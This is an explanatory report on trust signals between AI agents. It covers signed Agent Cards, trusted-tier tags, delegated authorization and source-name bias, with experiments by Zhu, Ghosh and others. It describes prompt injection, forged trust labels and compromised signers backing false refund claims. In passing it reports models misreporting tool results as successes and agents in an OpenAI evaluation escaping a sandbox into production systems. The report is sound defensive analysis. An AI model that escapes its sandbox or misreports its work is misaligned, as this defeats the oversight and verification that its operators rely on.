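# Provenance and Trust Signals Between AI Agents, and How They Are Forged or Misread

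## What trust signals say, and what they leave open

AI agents are programs built on a language model that read messages, make decisions and act through tools. They increasingly work in teams, so much of what one agent knows comes from other agents' messages. A trust signal is anything attached to such a message, apart from the content itself, that bears on how far the receiver should believe or obey it. Examples include a digital signature, a tag reading "trusted", and the name of the system the information supposedly came from. Protocols such as Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardise how messages travel, but Ghosh (2026) observes in *PCM* that neither lets a receiver check, without relying on the sender, what the sender reports having done.

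Ghosh gives an example in which agent A asks agent B to refund 120 dollars on order 81. The request includes three claims: a person named Alice approved refunds of up to 200 dollars on this order, the refund tests passed, and A fetched the order from the right server. B has only A's word for these claims. A may have read a web page with planted instructions that changed its behaviour (prompt injection). Its model may have reported a failed tool call as a success. Another process may also be sending messages in A's name.

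If the message arrives with a valid signature, B can tell whose key signed it, but not yet whether Alice approved anything. If it carries the tag "trusted" instead, B can tell only that someone added the tag. If the message attributes the approval to the finance system, B can tell only that the sender wrote those words. B might reasonably pay in some of these cases, but it would need more information than the signal alone provides.

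### Five questions that readers run together

Five separate questions hide in "can B trust this message?":

1. Who sent it?
2. Did anyone alter it on the way?
3. May the sender approve this action?
4. Where did the content originate?
5. Is it true?

Authentication checks both who sent a message and whether it was altered, usually with a digital signature (the next section explains how software checks one). It protects B against impostors and tampering in transit, but not against a sender that is mistaken or under someone else's influence, because, as Ghosh puts it, a lying agent with its own key "signs its own lie".

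Whether the sender may approve the refund is a matter of authorization. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates authorization from delivery with a similar case, a 100-dollar expense claim. An agent can carry a signed approval to the payment desk without having the right to sign one. Another agent may have that right but no access to the payment tool. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) notes that security practice long treated authorization as a proxy for trust, assuming that a program with permission would behave predictably. This assumption fails for agents, because one with permission to read e-mail may use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links, depending on the text it has just read.

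A message's origin differs from its sender when the sender passes on something it did not produce. If A forwards a customer's complaint to B that a parcel never arrived, A is the sender and the customer is the origin. B can have a perfect record of that chain even if the parcel did arrive. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) applies this to the design of a memory system, where the software can keep a quotation and its attribution without accepting the content as a verified fact about the world.

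None of the earlier answers settles whether a claim is true. According to *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), the World Wide Web Consortium's specification for digitally signed credentials, verifiability "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". A claim can also stop being true. Alice may have approved the refund on Monday and withdrawn her approval on Tuesday, leaving a genuine record of an approval that no longer holds. Ghosh's protocol therefore treats a claim as a statement that something happened, and has the receiver grade it proven, unproven or failed. The unproven grade is useful because a claim that rests only on A's own report may well be true, but B should still know that nobody else has vouched for it.

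TechRadar's *Who's really behind the login?*, an opinion piece by a manager at an identity company, proposes that a business check five things about any agent's action: who is acting, who authorized it, what the agent can do, under what constraints, and whether the authority still stands. These are good questions about authority, but a refund could pass all five and still go to a customer who never paid for the order, because none of them covers whether the refund is owed.

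### Which signal bears on which question

The signals that agents commonly meet sort fairly cleanly by question, though their names do not always suggest the right one.

| Signal | In the refund example | Question it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | Software has checked A's signature on the message | Who sent it, and whether anyone altered it | Whether A may approve refunds; whether its statements are true |
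| Trusted-tier marker | The message carries the tag "trusted" or "verified" | Whether the sender or message belongs to a class that someone chose to trust or obey more | Who assigned the class and on what grounds; whether this claim is true |
| Provenance label | "From the order database, by way of agent A" | Where the content originated and whose hands it passed through | Whether the label is accurate; whether the database is right |
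| Source name | "According to the finance system" | Where the content supposedly originated | Whether the finance system ever issued it, and whether it is true |
| Reputation score | A has a score of 0.93 | None directly; it summarises how A behaved before | Everything particular to this message |

The trusted-tier marker is the hardest to read correctly because the word on it can mean almost anything. For example, *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), an individual's draft posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) but not adopted as a standard, defines a class named "Trust Tier 1 (Verified)". Members are eligible for financial transactions, among other things. To enter an agent in the class at activation, its operator can show control of the internet domain it claims, place the agent's founding record in a public log, or use a hybrid route. These are sensible checks on identity, but none of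 them covers the agent's later statements. If A holds this tier, B can learn something about A's registration from the "Verified" on its refund request, but nothing about order 81.

The June 2026 version of IETF's *AGTP-TRUST* also defines a trust score between 0 and 1 for past behaviour, separate from the tier. An agent in a lower tier, whose identity nobody has verified cryptographically, can still have a high score. This separation seems right, since a single combined number would hide whether an agent had a verified identity, a record of good behaviour, or both. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), a survey, likewise recommends evaluating whole networks of agents with a profile over several dimensions instead of one trust score.

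Another way to sort signals is by what backs them. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, find six bases for trust in current agent protocols:

- credentials that an issuer has signed;
- the agent's description of itself;
- cryptographic proof that an action took place or that a property holds;
- collateral that the agent forfeits for misconduct;
- reputation;
- technical limits on what the agent can do.

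Hu and Rong call the limits a substitute for trust more than a measure of it. B's operator could cap refunds at 50 dollars without forming any opinion of A. Self-description is the weakest basis for trust, and A2A relies on it heavily. Each agent publishes a card listing its identity and skills, and even a signed card fetched over a secure channel contains only what its owner chose to put there. Hu and Rong argue that a verified identity is still useful because without one nobody can trace a bad refund back to its sender, though an agent that has one may not be trustworthy.

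### Why a signal in the text differs from a check in software

A program that checks a signature takes the exact bytes of the message, the signature and the sender's public key, and computes whether the signature matches. If someone changes 120 to 1,200 after signing, the check fails. Politeness, urgency and official-sounding phrasing do not affect the result, because the program does not interpret the message.

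A language model works on one stream of text, broken into short pieces called tokens. The developer's instructions, A's request, the tag "trusted" and a sentence reading "signature valid" all go into that stream, and the model predicts what should follow. It holds no key and performs no signature calculation. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with databases. A programmer can write a database query so that the engine never treats a customer's input as a command, whatever the customer types. A language model has no such line between data and instructions, because "there is only ever 'next token'". Marking off the untrusted parts of a prompt makes manipulation harder, he allows, but does not remove the risk.

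So the same fact can reach B in two quite different forms. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the agent may see a written description of a proof, while the payment tool verifies the proof itself. The agent can detect an expired date or the wrong signer's name from the text, but only the tool can detect a defect in the cryptography.

*The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) points out that A2A carries the sender's identity in a header of the web request, not in the message body. The receiving software can check that header properly, but what the model learns depends on what the software copies into its text. Engineers often add a standing sentence there, for instance that all incoming A2A messages are untrusted. Han classes such labels as claims in natural language. They work if the software puts them where the model will read them and the model complies. An outsider who can insert text into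 the model's input can forge a label that looks genuine (discussed in a later section).

Some designers respond by taking the decision away from the model. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), which proposes a trust protocol for agents, cites earlier work on the limits of relying solely on a language model for security procedures, and uses it to argue for mechanisms that operate independently of the model. That approach suits questions with a computable answer, such as who signed and whether the signature is valid. Whether the parcel arrived is not that kind of question, so B still has to decide how much weight a signal deserves.

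### How far a signal should move belief

Probability theory has a rule for this, Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before B sees the signal, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how often the signal accompanies true claims, divided by how often it accompanies false ones.

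A tag that appears on 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones has a likelihood ratio of 90 / 5, or 18. If B's belief in a claim starts at 50%, the prior odds are 1 to 1, the posterior odds are 18 to 1, and B's belief should rise to 18/19, about 95%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 claims, half of them true, the tag appears on 450 true ones and 25 false ones, and 450 out of 475 is about 95%. Only 50 of the 525 untagged claims are true, so a missing tag should lower B's belief to below 10%.

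A tag that is equally common on true and false claims has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change an agent's confidence in a claim. This holds however official the tag looks, and whether it appears on 5% or 99% of claims.

The tag with a ratio of 18 makes a claim 95% likely to be true only if the claim was as likely to be true as false beforehand. If only one claim in ten is true to begin with, the tag raises the odds from 1:9 to 2:1, which is a probability of 67%. The ratio also depends on who is using the tag. If forgers learn to put it on 30% of false claims, the ratio drops from 18 to 3, even though the tag looks the same.

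The ratio also depends on which of the five questions B is asking. For the question "did A send this?", a valid signature has a very high ratio, because an outsider can hardly produce one without A's key. For the question "did Alice approve the refund?", the ratio depends on where false requests come from. If they all come from A, misled by a planted instruction, A signs them just as it signs true ones, and the ratio is 1. If every true request is signed but half of the false ones come from outsiders with no key, the ratio is 2, and a signature should raise B's confidence from 50% to 67%. Verified identity can therefore be evidence that a request is true, but only to the extent that it screens out people who would have lied.

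### Credibility and discrimination

An agent that sees no tags and accepts half of the 1,000 claims at random accepts 500 and judges 500 correctly. If it instead accepts only the claims that carry the tag with the ratio of 18, it accepts 475 and judges 925 correctly. If it relies on a tag that appears on 90% of true claims and 90% of false ones, it accepts 900 and judges 500 correctly.

The empty tag raised credibility, which is how strongly a reader believes a claim, true or false. Only the informative tag raised discrimination, which is how much more often a reader accepts true claims than false ones. With the informative tag, the reader accepted 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones, a gap of 85 percentage points, compared with no gap for the empty tag.

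Overall accuracy can hide whether a signal helps an agent tell true claims from false ones or only makes it accept more of both. If 95% of refund requests are genuine, an agent that pays every request is right 95% of the time without distinguishing between them, and any signal that makes an agent less hesitant will look like an improvement. Experimenters therefore need separate acceptance rates for true and false claims.

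Zhu and colleagues set each task in two versions that show the agent the same message and signals but differ in one hidden fact, which is whether the ledger supports the reimbursement. The agent can't tell the versions apart, so the signal's likelihood ratio is 1 by construction. If adding a signal makes an agent pay more often in both versions alike, the signal has made the claim more credible without helping the agent distinguish true claims from false ones. The agent may still be reasoning well, because outside the laboratory, senders who pass an identity check may well lie less often than those who fail it, and the agent can't know that the experimenters have fixed the ratio at 1. The paired design measures how heavily an agent relies on a signal. Whether that much reliance is justified depends on the ratio where the agent actually works, and measuring that ratio requires a separate count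 of how often the signal appears on claims already known to be true and on claims known to be false.

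## Signed identities and permissions, and how valid ones can back false claims

Suppose A's refund request reaches B with a digital signature, and B's software reports that the signature is valid. That result depends on five steps, each of which relies on a different party.

### From a key to a checked message

The process starts when a program generates two linked numbers, a private key that A's side keeps secret and a public key that it can give to anyone. Only the private key can produce signatures that pass a check against the public key. The pair proves nothing about A yet, and it is useful only while nobody else has the private key. The *card signing* documentation for AG2, a framework for building agents, therefore advises keeping the private key out of the program that serves requests where possible. Ghosh's protocol goes further by having a separate signing service hold every key,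 so that no agent ever sees one.

Next, someone has to tie the public key to a name. Usually an issuer checks who controls the key, then signs a certificate that pairs the two. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) describes a setup for Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, in which an identity service called SPIRE issues each running program a certificate. The certificate names the program by its trust domain, namespace and service account. Anyone who accepts the certificate trusts that the issuer checked properly. Under this naming scheme, two agents running under the same service account would also have the same name.

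A's software then signs the message. A signature covers exact bytes, but the same content can be encoded as different bytes, for instance if two programs list its fields in different orders. The software therefore converts the message to a standard form before computing the signature from the result and the private key. The signature ties the key to those bytes, but whether the message is true depends on whatever wrote it, because the software will also sign a message from a misled model.

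B's software repeats the conversion, obtains A's public key and tests the signature. A pass shows that nobody has changed the message since signing and that the signer had the private key. B then relies on its own list of acceptable issuers and on prompt notice of stolen keys. According to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, a post from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents, verifying an agent's credential establishes where it came from, while trusting its issuer is a separate policy decision.

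Finally, B's software passes the result to the model, perhaps as a line reading "signature valid, sender A". The model relies on the software to report the result accurately and to stop outsiders from inserting the same line.

### What an Agent Card declares, and what its signature covers

In A2A, the most commonly signed document is the Agent Card, which an agent publishes about itself. According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a card describes the agent's identity, capabilities and skills, the address for requests, and the login methods callers must use. The specification's sample card, for a route planner, names the company behind the agent, gives three addresses, requires a Google login and lists two skills, including calculating "the optimal driving route".

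A client can find an agent's card at a fixed path on the agent's web domain, look it up in a catalogue, or be configured with its address in advance. No standard catalogue exists (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*), so a company with many agents has to build or buy one.

The signature covers the card's content except the signature block and some fields left at their default values. If someone changes the address where the agent receives requests after the card is signed, the check fails. The signature also covers the skill descriptions, but the route planner's owner could sign a description containing the word "optimal" even if the routes are poor.

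How much the signature shows about the owner depends on where the client gets the public key. The client can use a store of keys it already trusts or follow a web address given in the signature block. If it follows the address and checks nothing else, a valid signature shows only that the signer controls the key at that address. A stranger could set this up for their own card. Ghumare therefore treats signing as protection for the card's integrity. The client still has to decide whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

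Nothing in the card ties it to the program serving it, either. Red Hat is working on this in Kagenti, a Kubernetes tool for managing agents. When an agent starts, a helper program fetches the agent's identity certificate and uses it to sign the card. Kagenti then checks the certificate's chain of issuers and confirms that the agent runs under the account expected for that card. Operators can choose whether a mismatch makes Kagenti mark the card as untrusted (strict mode) or log a warning and continue to trust the card for discovery (audit mode). Red Hat acknowledges that if attackers compromise the system that builds the software, they could put an altered card into a genuine program, and the identity check would still pass.

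A client reads the card of the agent it is about to send work to, so in the refund example A reads B's card. A valid signature on the card helps A avoid sending the request to an impostor, but B learns nothing about A from it. B identifies A from a credential sent with the request, such as an access token in a web header. AGNTCY's list of the fields in an A2A message does not include a signature, so the refund request need not be signed unless the deployer adds a signing scheme.

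### What A2A requires and what it leaves to the deployer

A2A reached version 1.0.0 in March 2026, and version 1.0.1 followed in May. Signing a card is optional under version 1.0. The specification uses MUST for requirements, SHOULD for recommendations and MAY for options.

| Matter | Status in A2A version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Making an Agent Card available | MUST |
| Encrypting connections in production | MUST |
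| Authenticating every incoming request | MUST |
| Signing the card | MAY |
| Verifying at least one signature before trusting a card | SHOULD |
| Checking the server's web certificate | SHOULD |
| Deciding which caller may do what | Required, but each deployer sets the rules |
| What an approval covers, how long it lasts, how to withdraw it | Not defined |

A deployment can thus use unsigned cards and still meet every mandatory rule. If its owner has written a permissive policy, it can also authenticate A correctly and let A refund anything.

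The last row matters because version 1.0 lets an agent stop mid-task and ask for authorization. If the client that receives the question is itself an agent, it can pause its own task and pass the question up until it reaches a person. According to a working draft of the specification that AGNTCY quotes, an agent must not treat the pause itself as permission. It also must not assume that a credential obtained during the pause covers later messages in the same task, unless the deployer, the issuer or an extension has defined it that way. If Alice approves one refund when B stops to ask, B can't assume she has approved the next.

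AGNTCY also identifies an obstacle to finer permission rules. An A2A message has no field for the operation the sender wants, so the receiving agent infers it from free text. A deployer who wants to allow refunds but forbid closing accounts has no named operation to check at that point. An extension could let the sender declare the operation, but AGNTCY adds that the receiver must use the declaration only to narrow what the sender could already do. Otherwise, the sender could gain a permission by claiming it.

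### Delegated permission

Instead of operating the payment tool herself, Alice gives A permission to act for her within limits. A may pass part of that permission to another agent. B needs to know the terms of this delegated permission as well as A's identity.

Biometric Update's *Indicio*, a report on a webinar by Indicio, which sells identity credentials, gives a hypothetical case in which the terms of an agent's permission are missing. Sarah lends her AI assistant her frequent-flyer login so that it can watch fares. One night the assistant redeems 120,000 of her miles. The airline can't tell whether Sarah, her husband or an intruder gave the order. If the assistant had its own key, the airline would know which agent acted, but still not on whose instructions. Indicio has a commercial interest in this problem, but its point about shared logins holds even without its product, because the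 login Sarah lent for watching fares also let the assistant spend her miles.

The same report relays a World Bank recommendation that every grant of authority should record the person represented, who granted the authority, the agent, the permitted acts and their limits, the period of validity, the current status, and whether the agent may delegate further.

Ghosh turns such a record into something software can check. In his example, Alice's grant lets A refund at most 20,000 cents on order 81, lasts one hour and does not let A pass it on. B's software compares the 12,000 cents requested with the limit and the order number with the one in the grant. If a grant allows delegation, each new link may only narrow the one before it, so an agent with a 20,000-cent limit could pass on a limit of 15,000 cents but not 25,000. The receiver checks the whole chain back to a recorded approval by a named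 person.

This stops an agent further down the chain from enlarging its own powers, but A can still request an unjustified refund within the limits. Ghosh accepts that a misled agent can ask for anything its grants allow. The limit caps the loss at 200 dollars on one order.

AGNTCY distinguishes standing authority, which an agent holds until someone changes it, from task-bound authority, which covers one piece of work and ends with it. Its tools can already enforce standing authority through rules about which named tools an agent may call and which calls need a person's approval, but they do not yet issue task-bound permissions. Even task-bound permissions would leave out some of the user's conditions. In AGNTCY's example, an engineer asks an agent to find out why a checkout page is slow and to fix it if that's safe. A permission can specify the action "restart" and the service to restart,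 but no resource server can test a request against "if that's safe".

AGNTCY argues for task-bound authority partly by citing a recent OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, in which agents escaped their sandbox and reached production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This seems like weak support, because the agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and narrower permissions do little to stop an agent that isn't relying on the permissions it was granted. The example of Sarah's miles supports the argument better.

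### Delivering, authorizing and executing

Zhu and colleagues represent message delivery, authorization and execution as three separate networks. The communication network records which agents can message which others. The authorization network lists the groups of signers who can jointly approve each protected action. The execution network records who can request the action from the tool and whether the tool checks a proof before carrying it out.

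A relay that forwards Alice's approval appears in the first network but may not appear in either of the other two. Adding five more relays would lengthen the approval's history without giving it more authority. B might also be able to call the payment tool directly without having the right to approve payments. If the tool doesn't check any proof, B can make a payment with access alone.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the delivery route by itself affects what agents do. They ran 120 tasks on four models, 12,480 calls in total, and sent the same final message by different routes. They found no large effect in any of the 27 comparisons. They had defined a large effect in advance as a difference of at least 10 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval excluding zero. The result is unsurprising, since the final text gave the deciding agent no extra information about the route.

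Routes did matter when the relays could rewrite the message. In one signing arrangement, switching from one route to another reduced payments on false claims by 33.3 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 16.7 points for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The same switch raised them by 6.7 points for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and left them unchanged for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. The routes differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show which difference was responsible. On the better route for GPT-5.4 and Claude, at least 97.5% of valid proofs arrived intact. A proof can therefore arrive intact even when relays have changed the words around it, and its signature gives B no assurance about those words.

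### The verification rule

Zhu and colleagues also specify what the tool should check before it acts. A proof consists of signed attestations, which are statements by particular parties that something happened or holds. The tool accepts a proof for an action only if it meets all three conditions:

accept = bound to this action AND fresh AND signed by a qualified group

Signed content is bound only if it matches the claim, object, version, scope and requested action. If B asks to refund order 81, an approval for order 80 fails this test, and so does an approval only to view order 81. A proof is fresh only while it is within its stated time limits.

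The policy for each action lists qualified groups, and a proof meets the third condition if it has authentic signatures from every member of at least one group. For example, if any two of Alice, Bob and Carol can approve an action, the qualified groups are Alice and Bob, Alice and Carol, and Bob and Carol. A proof with two signatures from Alice fails, because the tool counts each party once.

This is much stronger than checking who sent a message, because A's own signature no longer helps unless A is one of the approvers. But none of the three conditions tests whether the customer is owed a refund, so if Alice and Bob both sign a false statement about the right order within the time limit, the tool has to accept it.

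### The authority cut

How many parties would an attacker have to control to obtain such a proof? Zhu and colleagues call this number the authority cut and define it as the size of the smallest qualified group:

authority cut = minimum number of signers in any qualified group

The cut is the smallest number of signers whose signatures can be enough for a valid proof. It is one if a single signature is enough, and two if two named people must both sign (separation of duties) or if any two of three must sign. An attacker who controls a group whose signatures are enough can construct a valid proof of a false claim, but one who controls fewer signers than the cut can't.

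The cut is the number of compromises an attacker needs, and it doesn't reflect how likely they are. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each signer, independently. With one designated signer, the chance of a valid false proof is 10%. If any one of three people can sign alone, it is 27.1%, although the cut is one in both cases. With two signers who must both sign, the chance is 1%. If the deployer adds a spare approver for holidays, so that any two of the three can sign, it rises to 2.8% because the attacker has three pairs to choose from, but the cut is still two.

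The result depends on four assumptions:

- Separate parties control the signing keys, and nobody can forge or share them.
- Honest signers do not sign false claims that lack support.
- A compromised signer can sign any properly formed false claim.
- The tool that checks the proof can't look up the facts independently.

If Alice's and Bob's keys are on one server, a single break-in yields both signatures, so a policy that nominally takes two compromises to defeat can fail after one. Replayed proofs or a compromised checking program also invalidate the bound on constructing a false proof. If a payment route skips the check, the bound still holds, but an attacker who uses that route needs no proof.

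The second assumption looks the most fragile if the signers are AI agents. Language models sometimes report tool results that never occurred, as Ghosh notes, so an agent may sign a false statement even if no one has attacked it. The agents' mistakes may not be independent either. If two approving agents read the same misleading summary, both could sign the same false claim. A second signature adds most when its signer has looked at different evidence, for example if one approver checks the payment record and the other asks the courier about the parcel.

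The third and fourth assumptions favour the attacker. A tool that could check the delivery record might reject a false claim even if the claim had a full set of signatures.

### What models requested above and below the cut

In a study of 7,440 calls, Zhu and colleagues varied the signing rule and the number of compromised signers, and recorded how often the model requested the protected action when the claim was false. Only Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron 3 Super passed the study's validity checks. The figures below are for these requests, which may or may not lead to a payment.

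| Model and signing rule | Authority cut | No signer compromised | One compromised | Two compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, one signer | 1 | 0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude, two who must both sign | 2 | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude, any two of three | 2 | 0% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Nemotron, one signer | 1 | 50.0% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Nemotron, two who must both sign | 2 | 50.0% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Nemotron, any two of three | 2 | 40.0% | 46.7% | 73.3% |

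Claude never requested the action below the cutoff. Under the one-signer rule, the rate at which it requested the action rose from 0% to 40% once the single signer was compromised, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23 to 57 points on the increase. All the claims were false, so the valid proof made Claude wrong more often. This needn't be a fault in Claude's reasoning, since the error came from the signer and an approval from the right person is normally a good reason to pay.

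Claude almost stopped acting under the two-of-three rule, asking for the action in just 0.8% of the cases where the claim was true. That would keep false payments low under any signing rule, so the rate of only 3.3% false requests with two signers compromised is weak evidence that the rule itself protected Claude.

No valid proof of a false claim could exist in any of Nemotron's five below-cut conditions, yet it requested the action in 40% to 50% of cases in four of them and in 63.3% in the fifth. The signing rule limits which proofs an attacker can construct, but a model can still request the action without a valid proof. The rule therefore protects the money only if the tool refuses such requests, as a later section discusses.

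A later check gave much cleaner results. Over 80 tasks and 960 calls, Llama 4 Maverick requested the action in 0% of false cases below the cut and 100% at the cut, under all three signing rules. It also completed every task in which the claim was true. These results are weak evidence about models in general, because Zhu and colleagues chose models for the check partly by how they behaved in a pilot. Claude and Nemotron formatted their answers correctly but failed the behavioural controls, which left only Llama. The results also don't show that Llama is careful about proofs, because in a separate experiment it requested the action in 54.2% of cases with an invalid proof. The check does confirm that once the compromised signers form a qualified group, a false claim can pass every test and the tool will carry out the action.

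### How a genuine credential backs a false claim

Ghosh built a benchmark of 926 messages between agents, using real test runs, web requests, file changes and human approvals. Of these, 712 contain false claims. Basic A2A accepts all 712. Ghosh modeled six deployed protocols from their specifications, including A2A with signed Agent Cards, and the models accept between 504 and 712 of the false claims. Three of the other protocols combined still accept 51.3%.

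These percentages depend on the mix of false claims, which Ghosh chose while proposing a rival protocol. Signature schemes also aren't designed to detect false test reports, so failing to do so is hardly a defect. The benchmark's distinctions between kinds of failure are more useful than its percentages, because different kinds call for different remedies.

**The signer misreports its own work.** Agent A runs the refund tests, misreads a failure as a success and signs the result. Because the signature is genuine, checking it more carefully can't catch the error, but having a different party run the tests and record the outcome can help. In the benchmark, Ghosh's protocol graded as unproven all 72 claims that rested only on the agent's own report.

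**Someone else controls the signer.** If a thief copies Alice's key, the thief's approvals pass the same checks as hers. Requiring a second signer means the thief must compromise another key, provided that key is truly separate. Keeping keys in one well-guarded service makes them harder to steal from individual agents, but a breach of that service could expose many keys. Ghosh states that his protocol offers no protection if the signing service is compromised or its key leaks.

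**The approval has expired, or no longer holds.** B can detect an expired approval by checking the time, but not one that Alice has withdrawn early. If she changes her mind ten minutes into a one-hour approval and B checks only the expiry time, A can still use it for another fifty minutes. Facts can also change within the period. Ghosh's own protocol accepted ten false claims, and in each case a set of tests passed, someone changed the code, the tests then failed, and the sender cited the genuine record of the earlier pass. Shorter time limits reduce the exposure, but to remove it B has to ask about the current state before paying.

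Models can sometimes tell from the text that an approval is old. Zhu and colleagues presented ten kinds of defective proof over 30 tasks, and reusing an out-of-date proof was the only defect with a large effect in at least three of the four models. It reduced requests for the action by 73.3 points in GPT-5.4, 40.0 in Claude and 33.3 in Nemotron, but by only 3.3 in Llama. A model can reason about a visible date, though evidently not every model does.

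A genuine approval can appear to cover something the person never approved. Agents in Ghosh's system choose the identifiers of their own tool calls, so a person's approval of a call named "refund-81-approved" may only cover reading a file. The approval record is authentic, but the name wrongly suggests that someone approved a refund. His protocol therefore ignores the name and compares what the person actually decided with what the sender now claims.

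Two programs can interpret even exact terms differently. Ghosh found this with network addresses, web links and test commands, even though the bytes, and so the signature, were identical. The approver's software might show one destination while the program that carries out the action contacts another. He proposes accepting only forms that every verifier reads the same way and grading anything else as unproven.

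A mismatch can also arise when the approver sees too little of the request. When a rule in AGNTCY's system requires a person's consent, a phone notification shows the calling agent, the receiving agent and the tool. For a refund, Alice would see that A is asking B to use the refund tool, but she wouldn't see the order or the amount. AGNTCY argues that an approver needs to see both the original objective and the specific action requested. If Alice never saw the 120-dollar amount, her signature is poor evidence that she agreed to it.

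## How source names and titles change what a model accepts

In the refund example, A may write that the refund is approved "according to the finance system". Those words can affect what B does even if nobody has checked them, because language models accept the same statement more readily from some named sources than from others. This tendency is called source preference.

To measure how a source's name affects a model, researchers have to separate the name from everything that usually comes with it. An agent that picks more hotels from one booking site than from another may be picking better hotels, or the ones at the top of the list. Researchers therefore usually keep the content fixed, swap the named source and measure how much the model's answers change. They also vary the order of the options, because models often favour an option for its position. Most of these experiments used documents,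 search results and exam questions rather than messages from other agents, but the name reaches the model as text either way.

### Measuring the pull of a name

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) invented both the facts and the sources, so that a model's knowledge of the real world could not decide the answer. They built 7,440 pairs of conflicting records about fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities. The two records in a pair differ in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and both versions are plausible. The model reads both and picks an answer, first with no sources named and then with each record attributed to a government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media user.

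The metric compares the two runs:

source preference = P(answer A, sources named) − P(answer A, no sources named)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50% when neither record has a source. If that rises to 65% when A is attributed to a civil registry and B to a social media user, the source preference is 15 percentage points in favour of the registry. Subtracting the 50% removes any preference for A that the model had without sources. Schuster and colleagues averaged the result over all the pairs, showing each pair in both orders.

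They tested 13 open-weight models, meaning models whose internal parameters anyone can download. The overall ranking put government first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. Every model also favoured a record with a named source over one marked "No source available", so an agent can gain some credibility for a claim by attributing it to almost anyone. (Repeating a claim can overturn the ranking, as a later section describes.)

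Forcing a model to choose could create a preference it wouldn't otherwise act on, so Schuster and colleagues repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered". This would have been a sensible choice, since the model had no way to check either record, but eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 13%. The ranking of sources stayed the same in 11 of the 13 models.

Neither answer in these pairs is true, so choosing the government agency's answer doesn't make a model less accurate. The test also reads the answer from the model's probabilities without letting it reason first, and the models come from families released in 2024 and 2025. Newer models that reason at length before answering might behave differently.

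### Real names, and whether models recognise them

Models can prefer one text over another because of the real source named on it. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories, research papers or product offers with the same meaning but different named sources, and asked which was better by some standard, such as journalistic quality. The larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the sources similarly. The 12 included GPT-4.1 Mini and several models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, all of them older and weaker than the leading models of 2026.

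The models' preferences depended on the subject. When recommending papers for a seminar, they chose the one attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health and medicine, but only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% of the time for groceries. This looks like a sensible use of reputation, because a medical journal's standing is poor evidence about a vision paper.

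Other results are harder to defend. For papers on computational linguistics, the models ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist conference on machine translation. They also often judged a source's prestige differently depending on whether its age was given as "K years old" or "established in year Y", although both give the same information.

Models also fail to recognise some of a source's names. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% under its handle on the social network X and 51% under the address of its X page. Its own website address didn't cause this drop. An agent could therefore give less weight to a genuine source because another agent cited it by an unfamiliar handle. Khan and colleagues also warn of the opposite error, in which a model trusts an imitation of a source's name as if it were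 the real source (a later section covers such forgeries).

Khan and colleagues tested whether names still matter when the content differs, using real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that shows left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles side by side. Most models selected more left-leaning and centrist articles when the outlets were named. Swapping the outlets' names between articles also shifted the selections, and articles with a right-leaning perspective were selected more often under a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. The experiment has no independent measure of which article was best, so it can't show whether readers would have been worse off.

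An operator can't reliably discover such preferences by asking the model. Schuster and colleagues asked their models which of two sources was more credible, in 195 combinations of model and source contrast. In 139, the stated preference matched the direction of the model's behaviour and was stronger, but in 38 it was the opposite of the model's behaviour. Khan and colleagues also found that the match between stated and observed rankings varied widely, and recommend testing a model under conditions close to its actual use.

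### Agents that search and choose

In a real search, sites offer different items, so an agent that prefers certain sources can pass over a better item. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 12 models acting as search agents on 4,822 requests: 1,500 for shopping, 786 for accommodation and 2,536 for scholarly papers. An agent wrote a query, received up to ten live web results and selected any number of them. It saw each result's title, snippet and web address but couldn't open the page. The models include several from 2026, such as Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek v4 Flash, but none is from Anthropic and most are small or fast versions.

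A separate language model, which did not see source names or web addresses, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. Its judgments agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Song and colleagues then paired results from different sources that met exactly the same requirements. They showed the agent each list in every rotation, so a list of eight results took eight runs and each result appeared once in each position. This let them compare how often the agent chose each of two matched results when they were in the same position.

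The raw difference in selection rates would depend on which rivals a source happened to face. They therefore fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for rating competitors from pairwise results, which gives each source a rating β, with the average source at 0. They converted the rating to a preference score:

preference score = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν·e^(β/2))

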